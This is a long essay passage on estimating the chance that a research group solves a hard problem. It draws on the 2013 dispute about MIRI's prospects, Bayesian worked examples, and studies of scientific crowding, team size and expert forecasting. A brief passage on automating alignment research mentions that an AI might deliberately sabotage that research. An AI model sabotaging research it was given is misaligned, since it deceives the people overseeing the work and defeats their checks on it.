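Cotton-Barratt's model has no term for the value of a solution. It gives the same odds to two problems with the same range of possible difficulties and the same history of failed work, even if one is a curiosity and solving the other could prevent a catastrophe. Many people find this hard to accept because a problem with enormous stakes feels as if it should be harder. Yudkowsky accused MIRI's sceptics of trusting that feeling and so reasoning backward from importance, which means inferring how likely people are to solve a problem from how much the solution would matter. People can also make this mistake in the other direction, when the stakes persuade them that somebody is bound to succeed.

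The pessimistic version comes from a reasonable argument in Hurford's thread, the one about well-tugged ropes. Important problems attract effort, and failure after much effort suggests that a problem is hard. Someone who knows only that a problem is important and still open therefore has some reason to expect it to be hard. But this inference depends on a guess about effort. Once they know how much work people have done, the problem's importance is no further evidence of its difficulty, unless the two are linked in some other way.

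### Two problems with the same stakes

Suppose every problem is either easy or hard. Each 100 researcher-years of work has a 50 percent chance of solving an easy problem and a 2 percent chance of solving a hard one. A forecaster who thinks a new problem is equally likely to be either kind should give the first 100 researcher-years a 26 percent chance of solving it.

Now take two problems that matter equally. Researchers have spent 500 researcher-years on one of them and failed. An easy problem would still be open after that much work only 3.1 percent of the time (0.5 multiplied by itself five times), and a hard one 90.4 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule:

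P(easy, given the failure) = 0.031 / (0.031 + 0.904) = 3.3%

P(the next 100 researcher-years succeed) = 0.033 × 0.50 + 0.967 × 0.02 = 3.6%

Researchers have spent only 20 researcher-years on the other problem. An easy problem would remain unsolved after that much work 87 percent of the time, and a hard one 99.6 percent of the time. The failure so far therefore lowers the probability that the problem is easy only from 50 to 47 percent, and the next 100 researcher-years have a 24 percent chance of solving it. The same group with the same budget is almost seven times as likely to solve the second problem as the first, although the stakes are identical.

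A problem's importance becomes useful for judging its difficulty when the forecaster does not know how much work it has already received. Suppose four in five important problems have received 500 researcher-years of work and the rest 20, while one in five obscure problems has received 500 and the rest 20.

| What the forecaster knows about an open problem | Chance that the next 100 researcher-years solve it |
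|---|---|
| 20 researcher-years have failed, and it is important or obscure | 24% |
| 500 researcher-years have failed, and it is important or obscure | 3.6% |
| It is obscure, and the past effort is unknown | 22% |
| It is important, and the past effort is unknown | 11% |

Learning that the problem is important halves the estimate for someone who knows nothing else about it, but doesn't change the estimate for someone who already knows how much effort has gone into solving it. The participants in the 2013 argument knew roughly how few people had worked on MIRI's technical questions. Anyone who knew this and still lowered their estimate of MIRI's chances because the stakes were high was adjusting for failed attempts that had never happened.

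People who accept this calculation can still reasonably disagree about what counts as effort on a problem. Wei Dai could accept it and remain pessimistic, because he thought the hard part of Friendly AI was philosophical and philosophers had worked on such questions for centuries. Yudkowsky, who did not think philosophers' methods were like his, would have counted almost none of that work. Dai would start near the 3.6 percent row and Yudkowsky near the 24 percent row, and neither would need to mention the problem's importance.

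### Other links between importance and difficulty

Some problems are famous because they went unsolved for a long time. If somebody had published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem within a year of Fermat's claim, few people outside mathematics would have heard of it. Anyone who judges importance by fame will therefore find that important problems are hard, partly because their difficulty made them famous. But this kind of fame comes from failed attempts, so a forecaster who has already counted those attempts should not treat the fame as further evidence of difficulty. Fame is still informative if the count is a poor measure of the effort. When people remember a problem mainly for the brilliant mathematicians who failed to solve it, their attempts are probably stronger evidence of difficulty than the number of years suggests. MIRI's problems had no such history in 2013, and most people who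 knew of them did so because of the stakes.

A better reason to connect importance with difficulty is that a result may matter because other results follow from it. If a solution to one problem would quickly give the solution to a second, the first can't be much easier than the second. Commenters in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* argued over an example from computing. Nobody had proved that P differs from NP (that some solutions are quick to check but slow to find), or that the encryption schemes in ordinary use are secure. One commenter pointed out that proving a scheme secure must be at least as hard as proving that P differs from NP, because no secure scheme can exist if P equals NP. The failed work on P versus NP is therefore also evidence that proving an encryption scheme secure is hard.

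Another commenter objected that the one-time pad, which scrambles a message using a random key as long as the message, is secure whatever the answer to P versus NP. The objection is correct, so the original claim holds only for schemes with short, reusable keys. The one-time pad also shows that people can sometimes get the practical benefit without proving the difficult theorem, although here they have to share a very long key in advance.

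Friendly AI has a link of the same sort. Shulman noted that MIRI's research was supposed to produce a safe AGI before anyone else built AGI. Yudkowsky defined success as constructing a Friendly AI, so the task was at least as hard as building AGI, which researchers had been trying to do since the 1950s. Wei Dai thought the order of the work made it harder still. He expected that a team would have to get most of the way to an AGI before it could start on many of the problems specific to safety, and that those would then take a long time compared with finishing the AGI. These are good reasons to expect a Friendly AI to be hard to build, but they are much less relevant to a theorem about self-rewriting programs, which somebody could prove without building anything.

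Most of a safety problem's importance comes from the circumstances in which people need the answer, not from what the problem implies. Those circumstances don't make the problem harder. For example, the question of how a program can keep its goal while rewriting itself matters because somebody may build such a program, but the mathematics would be the same if nobody ever did. Yudkowsky's remark that important things are "just things" applies to this sort of importance.

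Finally, a grand aim can consist of several problems. "Cure cancer" and "make AI safe" sound like single tasks because people name them after the benefit. Shulman told Yudkowsky that he could be convinced that a young scientist was a good prospect for work worthy of a Nobel Prize or Fields Medal. He said he would need much stronger evidence to expect ten such results from one person, since nobody had ever managed it. If an aim needs three results and a group has an independent 24 percent chance at each, the group has a 1.4 percent chance of getting all three.

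But a grand aim can also have several routes to it. If any one of the three results would be enough, the group's chance is 56 percent, compared with 1.4 percent if it needs all three. The benefit is the same size in both cases, so it can't explain why needing all three is harder. A forecaster who suspects that an aim combines several results should list them and say which ones the group needs, because "this is too important to be easy" leaves out that information.

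### Crowding in structural biology

How much we can infer about a problem's difficulty from its importance alone depends on how closely research effort follows importance. Structural biology is a good field for measuring this because its researchers produce many similar results and record the dates. They work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to study whether scientists compete more over promising projects and how that competition affects the quality of their work.

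They started with 128,876 structures that researchers had found by X-ray crystallography and deposited between 1971 and 2018. They kept 20,434 that were the first of their kind, so that a race to be first was possible. To measure a project's potential, they predicted how often other scientists would cite it in its first three years, using only facts available beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from, and how many papers already discussed it. The prediction explained about 18 percent of the variation in the structures' citation ranks. They counted a race whenever a second team had deposited its own version of a structure by the time the winner's became public.

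About 6 percent of structures at the 10th percentile of potential were in a race, and the rate was 3.8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile, an increase of more than 60 percent. This comparison leaves out structures from publicly funded consortia that care less about being first. Teams were also slightly larger on the most promising projects, with about 7.5 authors per paper instead of 6.5.

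Hill and Stein also ran an experiment, which avoids some of the problems of comparing different proteins. They asked structural biologists to imagine that they had promising early results, and randomly told some to expect publication in a leading journal and others to expect a mid-ranking one. Among the 309 who completed the survey, those told to expect a leading journal put the chance that another team was working on a very similar project at 72 percent, compared with 57 percent for the others. Hill and Stein then extended the survey to other fields, from ecology to social psychology, contacting nearly 100,000 researchers and receiving 8,237 complete responses. In every field, people expected more rivals when the project was likely to reach a leading journal, though the difference was largest in structural biology and was not statistically significant in one of the other fields.

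Important problems do attract more effort, but the difference is too small to support a strong inference about their difficulty. Suppose an ordinary problem has received 100 researcher-years of failed work and an important one has received 15 percent more, which is roughly the difference in team size. In the two-kind example, the next 100 researcher-years have an 18 percent chance of solving the ordinary problem and a 17 percent chance of solving the important one. Even with 60 percent more failed work, the important problem's chance is still 14 percent. Citations are an imperfect measure of importance, and the differences in effort may be larger for the most important problems. But to justify cutting the odds tenfold because a problem is important, a forecaster would have to believe that it had received far more extra work than this.

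The data also suggest that important proteins are not intrinsically harder. Hill and Stein measured a structure's complexity by its weight and the number of atoms and amino acids it contains. These measures strongly predicted how good the finished structure was, but were "largely uncorrelated" with potential. Human proteins, which were more likely to be in a race because of their medical uses, were if anything slightly less complex than others. This fits the idea that importance often comes from people's needs and not from the problem.

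There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. First, Hill and Stein suspected that their measures missed some of the difficulty, because the consortia, which had less reason to rush, also produced lower-quality structures for high-potential proteins and took slightly longer over them. Second, the archive contains only proteins whose structures somebody has solved. Membrane proteins, which sit in the walls of cells, are very hard to crystallise. They make up nearly a quarter of all proteins and an even larger share of drug targets, but only 1.5 percent of the structures in the archive. Hill and Stein left them out, and found that including the few solved ones made no real difference. A list of unsolved proteins would contain many more of them, and on that list the medically important proteins might well be the harder ones.

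Crowding can also make past failure less informative. High-potential structures were completed about two and a half months faster than low-potential ones, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. In the experiment, structural biologists who thought they had no rival planned to spend 17 months finishing a project, while those who thought they had one planned to spend 11. Rival teams that work in secret may also repeat one another's mistakes. If the 500 researcher-years in the earlier example came from five teams that each spent 100 researcher-years on the same approach, their failure lowers the estimate of the next group's chance only slightly more than one team's failure would, and that chance is closer to 18 percent than to 3.6 percent.

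### Important problems that nobody works on

Researchers crowd onto a promising project only if they agree that it is promising. Hill and Stein expected their result to hold best in fields with a well-defined map of unsolved problems, and less well where people are searching for new lines of inquiry. MIRI's work in 2013 was clearly the second kind. Few AI researchers thought its problems were important, and solving one would not have done much for an academic career. Yudkowsky predicted that safety breakthroughs would seem less exciting to other people than advances useful for building AI, even if the mathematics was just as difficult. MIRI's problems therefore attracted few researchers for reasons that had little to do with how hard they were to solve.

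But neglect can also be a bad sign. The mathematician Richard Hamming remarked that nobody at Bell Labs in his time had worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though success at any of them would have brought a Nobel Prize and as much money as anyone wanted. He refused to call them important problems, because to him a problem was important only if somebody had a reasonable attack on it, meaning a way to start that might lead somewhere. All three had enormous stakes and hardly any past effort, so someone who argued from neglect alone would mistake them for excellent projects.

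They show what the effort model misses. Able people often look at a problem for a few days, see no way in, and go back to something else. Nobody records those days as research. Suppose that a researcher who looks at an easy problem has a 30 percent chance of seeing an attack good enough to pursue, and that for a hard problem the chance is 5 percent. If ten researchers look and all of them walk away, the probability that the problem is easy drops from 50 to 4.5 percent, and the next 100 researcher-years have only a 4 percent chance of success. Ten people's brief, discouraging looks are then almost as bad a sign as 500 researcher-years of failed work. (This assumes that they judged independently. Ten students who repeat their supervisor's opinion count as one look.)

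Importance matters here because people are more likely to have looked at a problem if solving it would make them famous. Neglect is therefore a worse sign for a problem that is obviously valuable and widely known than for one few people have heard of. Shulman used this kind of argument against MIRI. Its research was supposed to be useful for building AI, so he would be surprised if it were extremely promising by the standards of leading AI researchers and yet "neglected by blunder". Those researchers had every reason to want better methods and had presumably considered where to find them.

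Shulman's argument is strong for the part of MIRI's work that would have helped anyone build AI, but weaker for the part that only made AI safe, because other AI researchers had little reason to look for that. Structural biology offers some evidence that incentives can cause neglect. Its publicly funded consortia aimed to cover the whole range of proteins, including ones other laboratories had passed over. Other scientists had published an average of 2.2 papers on a protein before a consortium solved its structure, compared with 6.7 for proteins solved by ordinary laboratories. The consortia's structures were also smaller and simpler, so many of the neglected proteins were evidently not too hard. The consortia may have picked the easier ones, but ordinary laboratories could have done the same and mostly had no reason to.

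A forecaster must therefore find out why a problem is neglected. In 2013 there were signs that few people had looked at AI safety in any depth. One participant, apparently on MIRI's staff, complained of not knowing how to get the AI researcher Andrew Ng to spend 400 hours working through the arguments. Shulman said that Bill Gates and the AI researcher Peter Norvig had considered the risk but thought it too early to act, and would attend to it if they saw AGI as close. Their judgement about timing was partly a judgement about whether anyone yet had a way to attack the problem.

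He also pointed out that society had addressed other remote dangers. Governments and philanthropists had spent tens of billions of dollars on nuclear and biological risks. They had also spent more than $100 million on asteroids, although he put the chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at about 1 in 100 million per year. Astronomers had an obvious way to work on the asteroid problem, since they could find asteroids with telescopes and calculate their paths, but nobody had a comparable approach for AI.

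Shulman made the same point by asking Yudkowsky whether, if it were 1960, he would prefer ten clever people trying to build a Friendly AI for twenty years, or a billion dollars and a large movement that started in 1990. Shulman wrote that at any given time there are many problems whose solutions are very important but whose time has not yet come. Yudkowsky said he would rather have both. The example is persuasive that 1960 was too early, since anyone working on AI safety then would have had to guess what AI would look like, but it doesn't show whether 2013 was also too early.

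Yudkowsky did claim to have an attack, saying that he could see a way to make progress and that the next problem was visible. He added that this had not always been true, and that he had stuck with the subject until he could state the tiling problem. By Hamming's standard, tiling is a reasonable thing to work on, because a clear mathematical question is a way to start. A clear question is much weaker evidence that the problem will be fully solved, since someone can see the first step without knowing how many follow. Yudkowsky's account also suggests a limit to Hamming's rule. If everyone waits for an attack before they start, nobody does the vague early work that sometimes produces one. The rule is better for forecasting a group's next few years than for deciding that a subject is hopeless.

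### Expecting success because the problem matters

The optimistic error is just as easy to make. A commenter in the 2013 thread observed that quite a few people argue that because a cause is important, anyone working on it must be doing important work. Another participant tried to avoid this error by saying that he believed in the mission and not in MIRI as such. He said he would look elsewhere if Yudkowsky decided that magic was the best way to make AI safe and began searching for the right wand and hand gestures. The stakes would be just as high if MIRI were using magic, so they can't be the reason to expect its mathematics to work.

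A subtler version credits a group by elimination. One supporter, who believed that AGI would be bad by default and saw nobody else working on the problem, concluded that a good outcome would have to be at least partly due to MIRI. This reasoning ignores everyone who might start later. It also assumes that AGI is bad by default, which, according to Shulman, surveys of AI experts at the time did not support.

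Supporters of an important cause also have a motive to overstate its chances. One person who gave MIRI about a 10 percent chance remarked that low odds are bad for recruitment and motivation. Supporters can feel that a little optimism is more justified when the cause matters more, so outsiders should rely less on how confident they sound.

A problem's importance can still justify optimism about the field as a whole, because it can attract more effort in the future. On the problem where 20 researcher-years have failed, a group that adds 100 has a 24 percent chance of success if nobody else tries. If the problem's importance becomes obvious and people put in 1,000 researcher-years in total, including the group's 100, the chance that someone solves it rises to 56 percent. With that much effort, the problem would almost certainly be solved if it is easy, and would have an 18 percent chance of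 being solved if it is hard.

The group's prospects get worse at the same time. If everyone is equally productive, its chance of being the one to find the solution is only about a tenth of the 56 percent, or 5.6 percent. The other 900 researcher-years would have a 55 percent chance without it, so its work raises the chance that anyone succeeds by less than one percentage point. Someone who is confident that the world will solve the problem because so much is at stake should therefore be less confident that any particular small group will make the difference by solving it. The group might do more by starting early and making the problem easier for later researchers.

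### What the 2013 charge answers

A forecaster can easily check for backward reasoning by imagining that the stakes disappear while everything else stays the same, including the past effort, the people, the deadline and what they have to achieve. If the forecast changes, the forecaster should be able to explain what connects the stakes to the chance of success. Yudkowsky's question about a "regular math problem" was close to this check, and it is a good reply to anyone whose only reason for doubt is that saving the world must be difficult. Such a person would have no answer, because MIRI's problems did not have a long record of failure.

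However, his version of the check changed more than the stakes. A regular maths problem has no deadline, needs one solution instead of several, and counts as solved when somebody writes down a proof. Furcas's main argument was about a race against people building unsafe AI, in which a safety method that arrives after the dangerous system is worth nothing. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that ordinary scientific races are not winner-take-all, and that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. The deadline in Furcas's race would lower a group's chances just as much if the prize were trivial.

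The race to build powerful AI exists partly because powerful AI is valuable, which attracts money and researchers. Importance usually draws effort to a problem in this way, and here it draws effort to the rivals' work. But a forecaster can look directly at how fast the rivals are moving, without inferring anything from the stakes.

Shulman's doubts about the number of breakthroughs also pass the check, because a project that needs several results on the scale of Pearl's causal networks is unlikely to get them all, whatever is at stake. His argument that MIRI was a small part of everything that would determine how AI turned out passes too. Yudkowsky did dispute the size of the task, but to dispute either claim he had to argue about the work itself. Accusing his critics of reasoning from importance could not show that fewer breakthroughs were necessary.

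Even if every sceptic had lowered their estimate just because the problem was important, correcting for that would not have justified the word "medium". In the example of the four mathematicians, a 10 percent chance of a full solution left only a 1 percent chance that the group made the difference. If the forecaster had halved the first figure simply because the problem was important, correcting the mistake would raise it to 20 percent. If the later steps stayed the same, the chance that the group made the difference would rise from 1 percent to 2 percent.

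The reply to the pure pessimist is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2013, because it depended on so few people having tried. By McAleese's count, hundreds of people now work full-time on technical safety, and they are spread unevenly across problems. A forecaster using this argument now has to show that a particular problem is still neglected, and find out whether the people who passed it over had looked at it first.

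## Adjusting for the group and weighing judgements of its approach

A forecaster can estimate a typical group's odds of success from past effort on the problem and the reasons for its neglect. Some groups that seek funding are better than typical, but most present themselves that way. In 2013, Shulman and Yudkowsky both thought that people differ enormously in what they can achieve, but they disagreed about how well one kind of success predicts another.

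### What a track record predicts

Shulman's first example was Mark Zuckerberg, whom he knew at college. He said that before Facebook existed he could have put Zuckerberg's expected wealth as an entrepreneur at nine figures, based on his intelligence, ambition and earlier work in programming and business. The example is somewhat weak because Shulman gave it after Facebook had succeeded, and he had criticised Yudkowsky for picking Google and Apple in the same way.

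Shulman's example from British politics is better because it includes a limit on how confident we can be. On a logarithmic scale, a young person who went to Eton, took a first-class degree at Oxford, led the Oxford Union and then became a junior party adviser has covered most of the distance to becoming prime minister. Suppose an ordinary person's chance is 1 in 10 million and this person's is 1 in 200. That covers two-thirds of the distance to an even chance, but still leaves a 99.5 percent chance of failure. Shulman said nothing could convince him that a particular young person would probably become prime minister, because elections, the economy and the fortunes of party factions add too much luck.

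Wei Dai gave the general rule in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*. If someone has done something "impossible", he expects them to be able to do other things that are about as hard and need similar skills. He thinks their chance of doing something much harder, or something that needs very different skills, is higher than before but still low.

An invented example shows why both parts of the rule hold. Suppose 1 person in 100 has a rare talent that gives them a 50 percent chance of success at a kind of project, while everyone else has a 10 percent chance. Someone tries three of these projects and succeeds at all three. The probability that they have the talent rises from 1 to 56 percent, and their chance of a fourth success is 32 percent, about three times their initial chance. Now suppose the same person tries a much harder project, at which talented people succeed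 1 time in 100 and others 1 time in 1,000. The three earlier successes raise their chance more than fivefold, but only from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

Failures matter as much as successes. If the three successes came from ten attempts, the probability of talent is only 2 percent. Shulman made this point about Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which attracted mathematical talent but was one of several attempts, including a book on rationality and a set of written exercises. Shulman thought most of them had wasted time and money. He also listed earlier projects that had achieved little. He thought the whole record was about what one would expect from someone with Yudkowsky's known abilities, so it gave no reason to sharply raise one's estimate of them.

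The skills an achievement demonstrates also have to match those the problem requires. An achievement is evidence that someone could solve a foundational problem only if people who could solve one are more likely to have that achievement than people who could not. Writing the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction on the internet can feel like strong evidence because it is extremely rare, but rarity alone doesn't meet this test. Shulman considered Yudkowsky stronger verbally than mathematically, and said he would be quite surprised if Yudkowsky reliably made mathematical contributions at the level of the best people in the field. He added that other people would do most of the work on a Friendly AI team, so a forecaster should look at the record of the whole group.

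Asking people who are good at spotting talent could save time, but their track records need checking too. Yudkowsky had thought that Quixey, a search start-up, was doomed because its idea wasn't good enough. Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, predicted success because he thought its founder would succeed at anything he tried. Quixey got further than Yudkowsky had believed possible (though it later closed, in 2017), so he raised his opinion of Vassar's judgement. Shulman replied that he had heard Vassar praise a number of people and projects like this, and that most of them had not turned out as well as Quixey. Yudkowsky had heard only one other such prediction, so he was judging Vassar's record from fewer cases than Shulman was.

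### The blind jury

Shulman proposed a blind jury, which would have measured what MIRI's workshops were producing at the time, whereas a track record describes a group's past work. He would have changed his mind only if the jury had found the workshops many times more productive than comparable researchers.

He had good reason to ask for so much. He already expected the workshops to do somewhat better per day than their participants' credentials suggested, because people arrive with ideas they have collected over months, do nothing but research there, and help one another. If a week-long workshop produces as much as a university group does in three months, the participants may just be writing up three months of earlier thought. A fair jury would need to know how long they had thought about the problem beforehand.

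Yudkowsky distrusted academic judges. He thought they would wrongly reject, for example, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them), and that until recently they would also have wrongly rejected the claim that high-carbohydrate diets are not necessarily healthy. He did not expect MIRI to satisfy such judges before the end of the world, and he didn't think it needed to.

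These examples are convincing only to someone who already agrees with him about them. Shulman considered nanotechnology, which he had recently discussed with Eric Drexler, its best-known advocate. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had called the technology possible and found no decisive argument against it. Progress was far behind Drexler's schedule, even allowing for less funding than he had expected, so those who doubted his dates had been largely right. On Shulman's account, the experts had done fairly well, and there had been no more thorough review because Drexler had never tried to arrange one.

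Even if Yudkowsky was right about academics, his objection applies mainly to unfavourable verdicts. Suppose a jury gives top marks to 30 percent of outstanding groups and 5 percent of ordinary ones. Top marks are strong evidence that a group is outstanding, because outstanding groups are six times as likely to get them. Missing top marks is only weak evidence against a group, because 70 percent of outstanding groups miss them too, compared with 95 percent of ordinary ones. A group that thinks its judges are too conservative therefore risks little by being judged, as long as donors understand this.

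Yudkowsky saw another problem with public tests. Shulman had said that two advances as big as Pearl's causal networks would satisfy him. Yudkowsky answered that MIRI should not publish advances of that size, though it might show them to a trusted expert on an oversight committee. This could be the right policy for dangerous results, but outsiders then can't tell a group with secret breakthroughs from a group with none, and they should not give either credit for work they haven't seen.

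Choosing the jury is also hard. When somebody asked whom a rich donor should hire to review MIRI's central claims, Yudkowsky said that people who spend years becoming experts on these questions tend to be sympathetic already, while most others make up objections on the spot. This selection effect is a serious problem for a jury deciding whether AI is dangerous, but less so for Shulman's jury, which only had to judge technical work.

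Open Philanthropy later published outside reviews of MIRI papers, which partly resemble Shulman's idea. One reviewer, asked what a paper would add to existing knowledge if correct, wrote that it was the first demonstration of its kind, as far as they knew. The reviewer also described the area as abstruse and generally avoided even by committed users of the relevant proof-checking software. The review is good evidence of progress, but it is easier to be first where few people work. A review of one paper also does not compare the group's productivity with anyone else's, which was the point of Shulman's test.

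### Team size

MIRI's supporters could also point to research that seemed to favour small groups in general. The best-known study is by Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which *Nature* published in a later version in 2019. They analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and scored each one on whether later work cited it alone or together with the older work it built on:

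disruption = (papers citing only the new work − papers citing both) / (papers citing either or both)

The first term counts papers that cite the new work but none of its references. The denominator also includes papers that cite the references but not the new work. A score of 1 means that later papers cite the new work and never its references, and −1 means that every paper citing the new work also cites its references.

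As teams grew from one person to fifty, disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5 percent for citations, but their papers were 72 percent more likely to be among the most disruptive. Because different people do different kinds of science, Wu and colleagues also compared each scientist's work in larger and smaller teams. About two-thirds of the effect remained.

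Disruption scores don't measure whether a paper solved a problem. One of their examples is the experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter theorists had predicted long before. It won a Nobel Prize in 2001 but got a low disruption score, because papers that cite it nearly always cite the earlier work too. They described small teams as finding new problems and large teams as solving acknowledged ones. If that is right, a forecaster who wants to know whether a group will solve an already stated problem should, if anything, prefer the larger team.

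The effect itself is now in doubt, because Huang and Xie (2026) argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that it comes mostly from the length of reference lists. Suppose ten later papers cite a new paper, six without citing any of its references and four along with at least one of them, while ten others cite only the references. The new paper's score is (6 − 4)/20, or 0.10. If it had listed twice as many references, more of the ten papers citing it would happen to share one, and more papers would cite only the references. If those counts became four, six and twenty, the score would be (4 − 6)/30, or −0.07, although the discovery is the same. Larger teams cite more references, which lowers their scores for a reason unrelated to their ideas.

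When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until papers by teams of every size had reference lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size. They then built a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time. The new index was better than the old one at identifying prize-winning and other celebrated work, and it gave large teams higher scores in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers from the same fields and decades. Huang and Xie made their claim about large teams only for scientific papers, so the results for patents and software may still hold.

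Team size and disruption scores could also be linked without either causing the other, because teams have grown over time while longer reference lists and more papers have pushed the scores down. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) discusses this critique by Petersen and colleagues and considers the question still open. Huang and Xie's results held within each decade, so a trend over time can't explain them.

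Even if the effect of team size were settled, it would be hard to apply to a safety group. The older study found exceptions in computing and engineering, where researchers publish mainly at conferences that its data left out. Both studies count only work that other people have cited, so neither includes teams that tried and produced nothing. They also measure success per piece of work, while a donor pays per person. If a solo paper is as likely to be highly cited as one by a five-person team, and each person working alone writes as fast as the team, five people get five chances working separately and one working together. A forecaster should probably not adjust the odds for team size, apart from counting how much work the group can do.

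### Whether researchers "stack"

Counting that work assumes that two researchers do twice as much as one. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, disputed this in *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* (2023). Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. Soares thought this didn't happen in alignment, because each skilled newcomer with a vision of their own pushed in a new direction instead of speeding up anyone else's work.

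If he is right, extra researchers still help by giving the field more chances of success, but nobody finishes any sooner, which matters a great deal if there is a deadline. Suppose four people each follow their own approach, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of success in ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 34 percent. A small group that concentrates on one approach should claim only the chance for that approach.

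If the work is serial, as Yudkowsky had argued, there is a limit to how much adding people can speed it up, even when everyone agrees on the direction. Suppose four people need ten years, and half of that time goes to steps they can't divide among themselves. Ten times as many people would need five and a half years, and a hundred times as many would still need just over five.

The AI systems that Shulman expected to speed up the work had two advantages, their number and their speed. Only speed helps with serial steps. At 1,200 times human speed, a chain of thought that takes a person fifty years would take about fifteen days. The claim that researchers don't stack is therefore a good objection to hiring a thousand people but a much weaker one to using fast AI. Speed can't shorten anything that happens outside the machine, such as a slow experiment or a person checking the result.

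The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined that last problem in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. His milestone was an AI that safely does this research at least as well as the top human experts. He argued that if people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build this research AI, since that is no harder, and the AI could then do the remaining work much faster. This is close to Shulman's argument, but Carlsmith spent most of the essay on how it could fail.

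His main concern was whether people can tell good research from bad. In some work improvement can be measured, and in most science experiments eventually expose a bad idea. But in what he called conceptual research, such as philosophy or deciding which dangers to plan for, people can only think about an answer and argue about it. He noted that experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't clear whose standard an AI should meet.

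More output makes this worse if nobody can check it reliably. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 definitions of what it means for a self-rewriting program to keep its goal, and ten of them are good. Reviewers who accept 90 percent of good proposals and 10 percent of bad ones will accept nine good definitions and 99 bad ones, so only about 8 percent of the definitions they accept will be good. If the proposals were proofs of an exact statement, a computer could reject every bad one.

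Carlsmith was still cautiously optimistic. He thought people could probably reach his milestone mainly through experiments like those they already run, and that the resulting systems could then run huge numbers of tests on ways of judging conceptual work. But he expected the full path to safe superintelligence to need conceptual advances that no experiment can check in time. He also warned that an AI might deliberately sabotage the research, and that alignment is such a young field that there are few examples of good work to train on.

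Extra labour therefore adds less on problems where work is hard to check, and a group with unusually good judgement is more valuable. But the difficulty of checking also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a group has such judgement.

### How well anyone predicts research

One commenter in the 2013 thread saw no reason why outsiders should expect to know more about MIRI's chances than the people at its workshops. The participants knew things that outsiders didn't, such as which approaches had failed and how close the next step looked. But they also had a motive to be hopeful. A colleague recalled Yudkowsky saying, roughly, that it would be hard to do top research while estimating a 1 percent chance of success. Yudkowsky firmly denied ever recommending a false belief. He gave outsiders no estimate they could use, and said that questions about the odds annoyed him because any honest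 answer would make him look arrogant.

Grant reviewers' scores offer a test of how well outsiders can judge a research plan. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) followed more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar publications, past grants and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer high-impact publications. The reviewers therefore learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' records alone.

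In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data for only the 102,740 funded grants that reviewers had ranked in the top 20 percent, since the NIH now often funds only about one application in ten. Within that group, the scores were poor at separating more productive grants from less productive ones.

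The two findings are compatible. With so many grants, even a weak relationship between scores and results shows up clearly on average, though it barely helps us choose between two good proposals. If a group has a 10 percent chance of an important result, a score one standard deviation better would raise that to about 12 percent, assuming the same proportional improvement as in Li and Agha's data. The real effect of review may be larger, because rejected proposals have no results to compare. But getting cited is much easier than solving a problem, and reviewers are unlikely to predict solutions better than they predict citations.

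*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which experts and a language model predicted which of two competing AI research ideas had worked better on a set of benchmarks. For 45 difficult pairs in language processing, the researchers recruited 25 experts and combined the answers of five for each prediction. The experts got 22 pairs right, about the number expected by chance. The researchers' model, which they had trained for the task and which could search for related papers, got 29 right. It was right about 77 percent of the time on the full set of 1,585 pairs, and about 64 percent of the time on new, unpublished projects.

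With only 45 pairs, luck could explain a good part of the gap between the experts and the model. Each group of five experts also spent only a bit more than 45 minutes in total on a prediction, or roughly nine minutes per person, while somebody at a MIRI workshop might have thought about one idea for years. The result is a good reason to distrust a quick expert opinion, favourable or not, but a much weaker reason to distrust the opinion of people who know the work well.

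Such models don't yet help much with foundational problems either. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training small models on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, where thousands of methods have scores on the same tests. There is no leaderboard for ways to keep a self-rewriting program's goal fixed. A model might also correctly pick the better of two approaches when neither solves the problem.

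So the commenter was partly right. An outsider who glances at a group's plan will probably not predict which idea works any better than its members do, but can count how often groups that sounded equally hopeful succeeded. If 50 groups each gave themselves a 50 percent chance and five succeeded, the next group that gives itself the same chance probably has about a 10 percent chance, however well its members know the subject.

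### Updating the base rate

All this evidence can change a base rate through likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio compares how often we would see a piece of evidence if the group was going to succeed with how often we would see it if the group was going to fail:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the group will succeed) / P(evidence, if the group will fail)

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

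A forecaster first turns the base rate into odds. A 2 percent chance is 2 to 98, or about 0.02. The forecaster then multiplies the odds by each ratio, and divides the final odds by one plus those odds to get a probability. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical group, with invented figures.

| Evidence about the group | How common if it will succeed | How common if it will fail | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success afterwards |
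|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (base rate) | – | – | – | 2% |
| It has solved a problem of similar difficulty in the same field | 40% | 10% | 4 | 7.5% |
| A blind jury ranks its current work in the top tenth | 30% | 15% | 2 | 14% |
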